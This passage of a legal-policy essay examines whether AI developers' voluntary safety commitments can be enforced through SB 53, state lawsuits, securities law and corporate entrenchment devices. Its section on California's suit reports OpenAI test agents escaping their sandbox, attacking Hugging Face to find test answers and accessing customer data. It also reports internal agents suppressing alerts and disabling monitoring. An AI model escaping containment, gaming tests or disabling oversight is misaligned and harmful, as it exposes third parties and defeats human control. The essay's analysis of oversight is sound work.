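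Even on the company's reading, the voluntary policy has some legal effect, because the ban on misleading statements covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty for falsely saying that it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban could not be used to enforce the policy if Anthropic openly admitted departing from it.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from their legally required framework, since they may be willing to publish more ambitious plans if they don't risk a penalty for each one. But readers who know that California requires developers to follow their frameworks could easily assume that the law also covers the better-known voluntary policy. Companies could prevent this misunderstanding by marking which commitments in the voluntary policy also appear in the framework.

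### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level of risk, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

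OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act by itself over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It had given this interpretation in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model.

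SB 53 doesn't specify who should resolve an ambiguity in a company's framework. Courts often read unclear contracts against the party that drafted them, and the same approach would make sense here, since the company could have written its framework more clearly. If courts instead accepted any reasonable reading the company offered, it could avoid commitments by wording them vaguely. If OpenAI's explanation in the system card narrowed the rule, it was arguably a material change to the framework, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify as one.

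The Midas Project could only publish its accusation and ask the attorney general to act, because SB 53 did not allow it to take these questions to court itself.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a separate event, a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and carried out the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that it lasted about two and a half days and involved around 700 agents. Hugging Face found that the intruders had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

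By August, 15 other states had demanded information about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month.

#### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's central accusation in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". OpenAI had repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

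One of the policies is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report based on the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that the framework called for.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The table sets them beside what OpenAI has said.

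| What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Its experimental models did compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| The attack was foreseeable | It had underestimated what the model could do |
| OpenAI did not monitor its tests as it had said it would | It had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 incidents | It gave investigators the larger figure itself, according to the complaint |
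| It put growth ahead of safety | It takes misalignment seriously |
| It obstructed the investigation | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general |

The last dispute is about what OpenAI handed over in response to subpoenas. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta describes the material in the complaint as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

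OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that depart from its instructions. These steps matter for what a court should order now, but they are a weaker answer to the deception claim, which mostly concerns what OpenAI said and did before the attack.

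#### The legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also claims that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Unlike the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people, the nuisance claim depends on the danger its tests created and could succeed even if OpenAI had never published a safety policy.

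OpenAI's internal policies are therefore mainly evidence in these claims. If OpenAI said it monitored its tests while its staff ignored the monitoring rules, the breach helps show that the statement was misleading. The rules can also show what precautions OpenAI thought necessary, which makes it harder for the company to argue that those precautions were unreasonable.

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Claims under the Unfair Competition Law and SB 53 can overlap, because a practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 fits parts of this case badly. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and most categories of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face could qualify more easily under the category that covers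 a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but the state would have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

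The court orders California seeks could matter more than the money. California has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices, remove the danger and give up any profits from those practices. If a court ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests in a particular way, the company could not drop that requirement by amending its framework, just as Facebook could not amend its FTC order.

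Bonta may have another basis for demanding safeguards. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a report in Politico, noted that Bonta had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI made that commitment to an official who can insist on it, whereas its published policies name nobody with that power.

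#### Whose attack it was

In the complaint, Bonta calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. At a press conference, he said that "OpenAI is responsible" and rejected passing the blame to machines (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Bonta's argument is about what people at OpenAI did. They built models with advanced hacking skills, removed or left out safeguards for testing, and ran the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If that conduct created a foreseeable danger, OpenAI can be liable for it even if the law never treats an AI agent's act as the company's own. The argument sounds like Diamantis's proposal to treat the acts of some software as the acts of the company that controls it, but it requires less.

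California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 unnamed defendants, and refers to them all as "OpenAI". This simplifies the account, but the state may eventually have to show which of them made the assurances and which controlled the tests. It has not named OpenAI OpCo LLC, the entity responsible for compliance in California, as a defendant.

#### What OpenAI knew

Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He infers this knowledge mainly from the company's own statements. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the complaint, it also knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the test environment.

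Ignoring the signs and missing them are different faults. A company that ignored them knew about a particular escape and carried on, while one that missed them may only have been careless. We cannot tell from OpenAI's general warnings which happened, because a company can know that a kind of accident is possible without knowing that one is about to happen. The best evidence would be internal messages from those weeks, which helps explain why the two sides are fighting over the subpoena. The difference may matter less for the nuisance claim, since the danger could have been foreseeable either way.

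Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites two later admissions by OpenAI: its disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Companies might respond by disclosing less. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but it allows them to publish summaries and redact sensitive details. Courts could help by giving companies credit for prompt disclosure when setting penalties.

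### Suits by other states and by nonprofits

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

Florida had made similar claims in its June suit. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reported that the complaint opens with a picture of an OpenAI blog post about working with experts to reduce risks to users, followed by the words "Not so." According to PPC Land (2026), the claims include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

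These suits mostly concern statements about a consumer product, not commitments about catastrophic risk. This gives the states an advantage in court, because they can point to customers who saw the assurances and used the product, and to people who allegedly suffered harm. If a developer breaks a promise to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, there may be no victim to point to.

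Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses on 12 November. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a California court to stop the companies from developing the most advanced models. They argue that the companies do not understand their systems and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm.

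The nonprofits' opening argument relies more on the companies' own warnings than on broken promises. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". These are avowals of belief, and Altman's is more than ten years old. They show that the speakers took the danger seriously, but a court would still need evidence about how dangerous the present models are and whether the safeguards in the companies' policies are adequate.

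To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They may be able to do so, because the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter the practice. Persuading a judge to halt a whole industry's research is likely to be much harder.

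### Safety statements in securities filings

Anthropic has made some of its most legally significant statements about its safety policy in documents for investors. In October 2026, it filed to sell shares to the public. As part of that process, it stated in November that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and then that it had met it. In the amended filing, as the nonprofits point out in their complaint, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover.

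A false claim in a registration statement, the filing a company makes to sell shares to the public, carries more legal risk than the same claim on its website. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under the filing can recover losses if it contained a material misstatement or a misleading omission. Unlike investors suing under the main anti-fraud rule, they do not have to prove that the company knew the filing was false or misleading. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements does not cover a company's first public offering, although courts still take clear warnings into account.

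These rules may help explain why Anthropic revised its wording so quickly. If a company warns that something might happen when it already has, investors can argue that the warning misled them. Once METR had said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold, continuing to call the crossing imminent could have become risky, regardless of what the company owed readers of its policy.

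Anthropic's statement is partly an opinion because it was based on what the company expected from future models. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing can still mislead investors if it omits facts about its basis that they would reasonably expect to learn. An investor who lost money could therefore ask whether Anthropic disclosed enough about the evidence for its forecast, much of which it had redacted from METR's published assessment.

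Section 11 compensates investors when shares lose value because of a misleading filing. It does not require Anthropic to follow its safety policy, and it does not protect people a model might harm. If Anthropic described a safeguard accurately in the filing and abandoned it a year later, shareholders who bought in the offering would have no section 11 claim over the change, even if the share price fell.

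## How a company can bind its later self

A company that abandons a safeguard a year after announcing it may be doing what has become best for itself. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, now called time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow later. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build anyway, the government's best course is to protect the houses. People who foresee this will build despite the announcement.

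A developer that promises to pause gets most of the benefit early, when the promise attracts staff, reassures governments and perhaps makes rivals more careful. The sacrifice comes later, when the company has a finished model that it has promised not to release. By then it already has the staff and the goodwill, so releasing the model looks better than it did at the start, even if nobody lied and nobody's values changed. Outsiders who expect this will trust the promise less from the beginning, so a developer that wants to be believed has a reason to make the promise hard to break.

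### When keeping a policy pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep its policy if

p × L ≥ G

where G is what it gains by departing from the policy, L is what it loses if others catch it, and p is the chance that they do.

If breaking a commitment is worth $2 billion and the chance of getting caught, p, is 0.9, the loss from getting caught, L, must be at least $2 billion ÷ 0.9, or about $2.2 billion, to deter the company. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, lowers the expected gain by only $900,000, so almost all of the deterrent has to come from customers, staff and investors. This is possible, because a company worth $500 billion would lose $2.2 billion if its value fell by 0.44 per cent. But if the breach is easy to hide and p is only 0.1, L has to be at least $20 billion.

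The calculation changes if the company amends its policy openly. Everyone can find out, so p is close to 1, but L is much smaller because the company has broken no rule and can present the change as an improvement. If an amendment would cost it $500 million in lost trust, it will amend the policy and take the $2 billion. Heavier penalties for breach won't prevent this, but entrenchment might. Entrenchment is an arrangement that makes a policy hard for the company to change later.

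Rivals also affect G. The table gives invented figures for a developer's profits, in billions of dollars, depending on whether it releases a dangerous model and whether its rivals release theirs.

| | Rivals hold back | Rivals release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 10 | 4 |
| Developer releases | 12 | 10 |
| Gain from releasing (G) | 2 | 6 |
| Loss needed to deter release, if p is 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

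When rivals release their models, a developer that holds back loses customers it already had, so G triples. L probably falls too, since customers who dislike the release have no safer competitor to turn to. In a market where the first company to release a model would capture nearly all the customers, G might instead be largest when every rival holds back.

Companies also have motives besides money. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026, which suggests that their leaders take some of the danger into account, making their G smaller than it would be on financial grounds alone. But leaders can change their minds or leave, and those who worry about this have a reason to bind the company while they still run it.

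### What the English Crown gave up

English kings had the same difficulty with their lenders. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast described how the Stuart kings imposed forced loans and how Charles II suspended payment on much of his debt in 1672. Lenders had little protection in court because the king could dismiss the judges, so they were reluctant to lend.

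After the revolution of 1688–89, the Crown could no longer raise taxes or rewrite the terms of its loans without Parliament, and judges later gained security of tenure. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. North and Weingast argued that the government could borrow so much more because it had lost the power to default at will. Some historians doubt that the constitutional changes explain all of the increase, since interest rates remained high for years.

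We can still learn from the mechanism. Many of the government's lenders had influence in Parliament, so the people who could block a default were often those who would lose money from it. For any device meant to bind an AI developer, we can likewise ask who can undo it and whether they would gain or lose if the company departed from its policy.

### Charters, trusts and founders' shares

A company could write a safety rule into its charter. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both incorporated, changing a charter ordinarily requires the board's approval and a majority of the shareholders' votes. That is harder than amending a policy, but shareholders profit from successful releases, so they are not very reliable guardians of a rule that could block one.

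Both companies are public benefit corporations. Their charters state a public purpose, and their directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of other people the business affects. This duty protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but seldom forces them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The board and a majority of the shareholders can also vote to give up the status.

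Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain from a risky release than shareholders do. But the trust cannot veto changes to the safety policy. If the board weakened the policy against the trustees' advice, the trustees could later elect stricter directors, perhaps after a risky model was already on sale.

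The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. The founders keep this control even if they give away most of their other stock, and lose it only if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. This is good protection against investors who want faster releases, but it does nothing to stop the founders themselves from changing course. To bind themselves, they would need other people who would refuse to release them from their commitments.

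### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

OpenAI has made some of its promises to officials who can take it to court. When it turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. It signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and accepted similar conditions from Delaware. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in all.

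The campaign considers one of these the most important. When directors of the new corporation make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not the shareholders' financial interests. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or even halt a release. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the nonprofit's board had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also on the corporation's board.

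OpenAI cannot cancel these undertakings by itself. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's governance rights, and they have reserved the right to go to court. The attorneys general have no financial stake in releasing OpenAI from its undertakings, so they are better placed than shareholders to refuse a change. But they are elected, and a successor may have little interest in enforcing the agreement.

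The concessions mostly govern who decides and which reasons they may consider. They do not fix the content of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can still amend. A rule about reasons is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a model before a rival can argue, perhaps sincerely, that OpenAI's mission requires it to stay ahead.

One of the concessions is also weaker than it sounds. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The signed memorandum makes that commitment subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law.

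#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, tried to enforce its founding promises as a private person. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the mission and profiting from it, and sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A jury in Oakland rejected the claims on 18 May 2026, finding that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

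The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding or whether it broke them. But it does show that such promises can be hard to enforce when a company changes gradually, as OpenAI did when it moved away from its original structure over several years. Critics have no obvious day on which to sue, and if they wait to see where the changes lead, they may sue too late.

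### How far Delaware lets a board tie its successors

A board might resolve that no later board may weaken the company's safety policy for five years. In Delaware, the resolution would probably not bind later boards, because Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of the business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

The leading case is *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998). While fighting a hostile takeover, Quickturn's directors adopted a rule that barred a newly elected board, for its first six months, from removing the company's main takeover defence if doing so would help a bidder that had supported the new directors. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the rule down because it took away power that the new board would need to manage the company, and Quickturn's charter contained no such limit. A safety rule therefore has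 a better chance of surviving in a charter than in a board resolution.

Boards have also tried to give up power by contract. The investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to let its founder, Ken Moelis, veto many of its board's decisions. In 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held much of the agreement invalid under section 141(a). Later that year legislators added section 122(18), which lets a company make such agreements with its current or prospective shareholders. It can promise them not to do something, or to do it only with their approval.

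The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on 20 January 2026, but only because the shareholder who challenged the agreement had sued nearly ten years after the company signed it. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid or rule on the new statute. The delay mattered because the court regarded the agreement as at most voidable, and delay can bar a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) describe the test for distinguishing the two as whether the company had any lawful means of achieving the same thing.

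The plaintiffs in both this case and Musk's lost because they sued too late. As a result, the arrangement restricting Moelis's board stayed in place, while OpenAI remained free of whatever its founders had promised.

Section 122(18) seems to let an AI developer sell one share to a safety nonprofit and agree not to weaken its safety policy without the nonprofit's consent. Only the nonprofit could release the developer from that agreement. Directors would still owe their usual duties to the company and its shareholders, so a court might sometimes refuse to enforce the veto.

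#### Contracts with outsiders

Boards routinely sign loans and supply contracts that bind their successors, and this is generally accepted as lawful. A developer could similarly promise its business customers 90 days' notice of any change to its safeguards. But the customers could waive that right, perhaps in return for a discount, even though other people would face most of the danger.

If the company broke the contract, a court would usually award customers only their losses, which might be small. The contract could specify $2.3 billion in damages, enough to satisfy the condition in the first example. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected.

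The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its values by contract when Unilever bought it in 2000. The sale agreement made an independent board responsible for the company's social mission, and most of that board's members choose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The following year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal while the case was pending, and the two sides settled.

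In December 2025, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, the new parent of Ben & Jerry's, introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which forced out the chair of the brand's independent board. That board had lasted 25 years and had made it harder for its owners to ignore the social mission. But the owners controlled the money, the executives and the sale of assets, and they eventually changed who could sit on the board. An AI developer that sets up an independent safety board but leaves those powers with the parent company should expect the same pressure on the board's membership.

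#### Consent orders

A consent order is a settlement that a court or agency can enforce, like Facebook's with the FTC. It is harder to escape because the company has to persuade the agency or court to change it, and neither earns money from releasing a model. But companies usually accept such orders only after a regulator accuses them of something, and the terms tend to address the conduct that led to the accusation. If California's suit over the Hugging Face attack ended in a consent order, the order would probably cover the monitoring of tests and might leave out biological weapons.

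### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators with access to a company's records can raise p, the chance that others learn when the company breaks a commitment. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

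Anthropic had broader rights to redact METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. This right to disclose is valuable because readers can trust a company's conclusions less if they know it has withheld important evidence.

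In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about these models.

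OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, including those the public can't see. The committee can halt a release, so a private report could have more effect than a public one if the committee is willing to act on it.

A second evaluator, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore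 be unable to reach a definite answer.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators but did not give them what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Promises to accept outside scrutiny can be time-inconsistent too. They are popular and easy to make in September, before any evaluator has asked for a particular file.

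Both companies have also worried about losing trade secrets. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that they sought significant control over publication for this reason. The concern is reasonable, but it gives a company a respectable reason to withhold almost anything embarrassing about its most advanced work.

A company can end outside evaluation by letting the agreement expire. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo will end within months, and an evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to soften its criticism. A contract for several years or a law guaranteeing access would help. Even then, evaluators can only reveal that the company has departed from a commitment, and someone else has to impose consequences.

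### Binding a company to the wrong act

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks rigid commitments are more dangerous than their supporters realise. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company predicted the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly.

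Karnofsky's best example is security. Anthropic's earlier policy required strong protection for model weights, so the company worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. He also warns that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

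This is a strong objection to entrenching detailed technical requirements years in advance, but a weaker one to entrenchment in general, because the people who judge that a commitment has become unwise are often the ones who would profit from dropping it. Karnofsky accepts that this worry is fair as far as it goes. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. Although no rule can reliably separate good reasons from bad ones, a company can choose who judges them.

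A developer can reduce the danger by making its commitment conditional. If it promises to hold back only while its rivals do, the promise no longer applies in the right-hand column of the profit table. A loss of $2.2 billion is then enough to deter a breach, compared with $6.7 billion for an unconditional promise. Anthropic's two duties to delay similarly depend on its competitors.

The policy also contains a milder conditional commitment. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model. Under all such terms, each developer may wait for the others to go first. A company also has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are not holding back.

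A company can also bind itself to a procedure and leave the result open. When METR first proposed these policies, with Karnofsky's help, it suggested that a developer could keep scaling if its rivals' conduct was dangerous enough and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, provided it told its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. This would let a company go ahead if it sincerely thought stopping would make things worse, but a company that merely wanted the revenue would have to make a very damaging admission first. Karnofsky now says he would tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk, which would probably make the clause easier to invoke.

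A procedure can also make a policy harder to weaken than to tighten. A developer might let its board tighten the policy at once, but require 90 days' notice and the consent of an independent body before weakening it. That body, whose members would have no stake in a model's release, could agree to drop a safeguard that had become useless or harmful, and could shorten the notice period in an emergency.

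Anthropic's policy already includes an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The board could abolish that review with an ordinary amendment. A stricter amendment procedure would have the same weakness if it appeared only in the policy, so the company would have to put it in its charter or in a contract that someone else could enforce.
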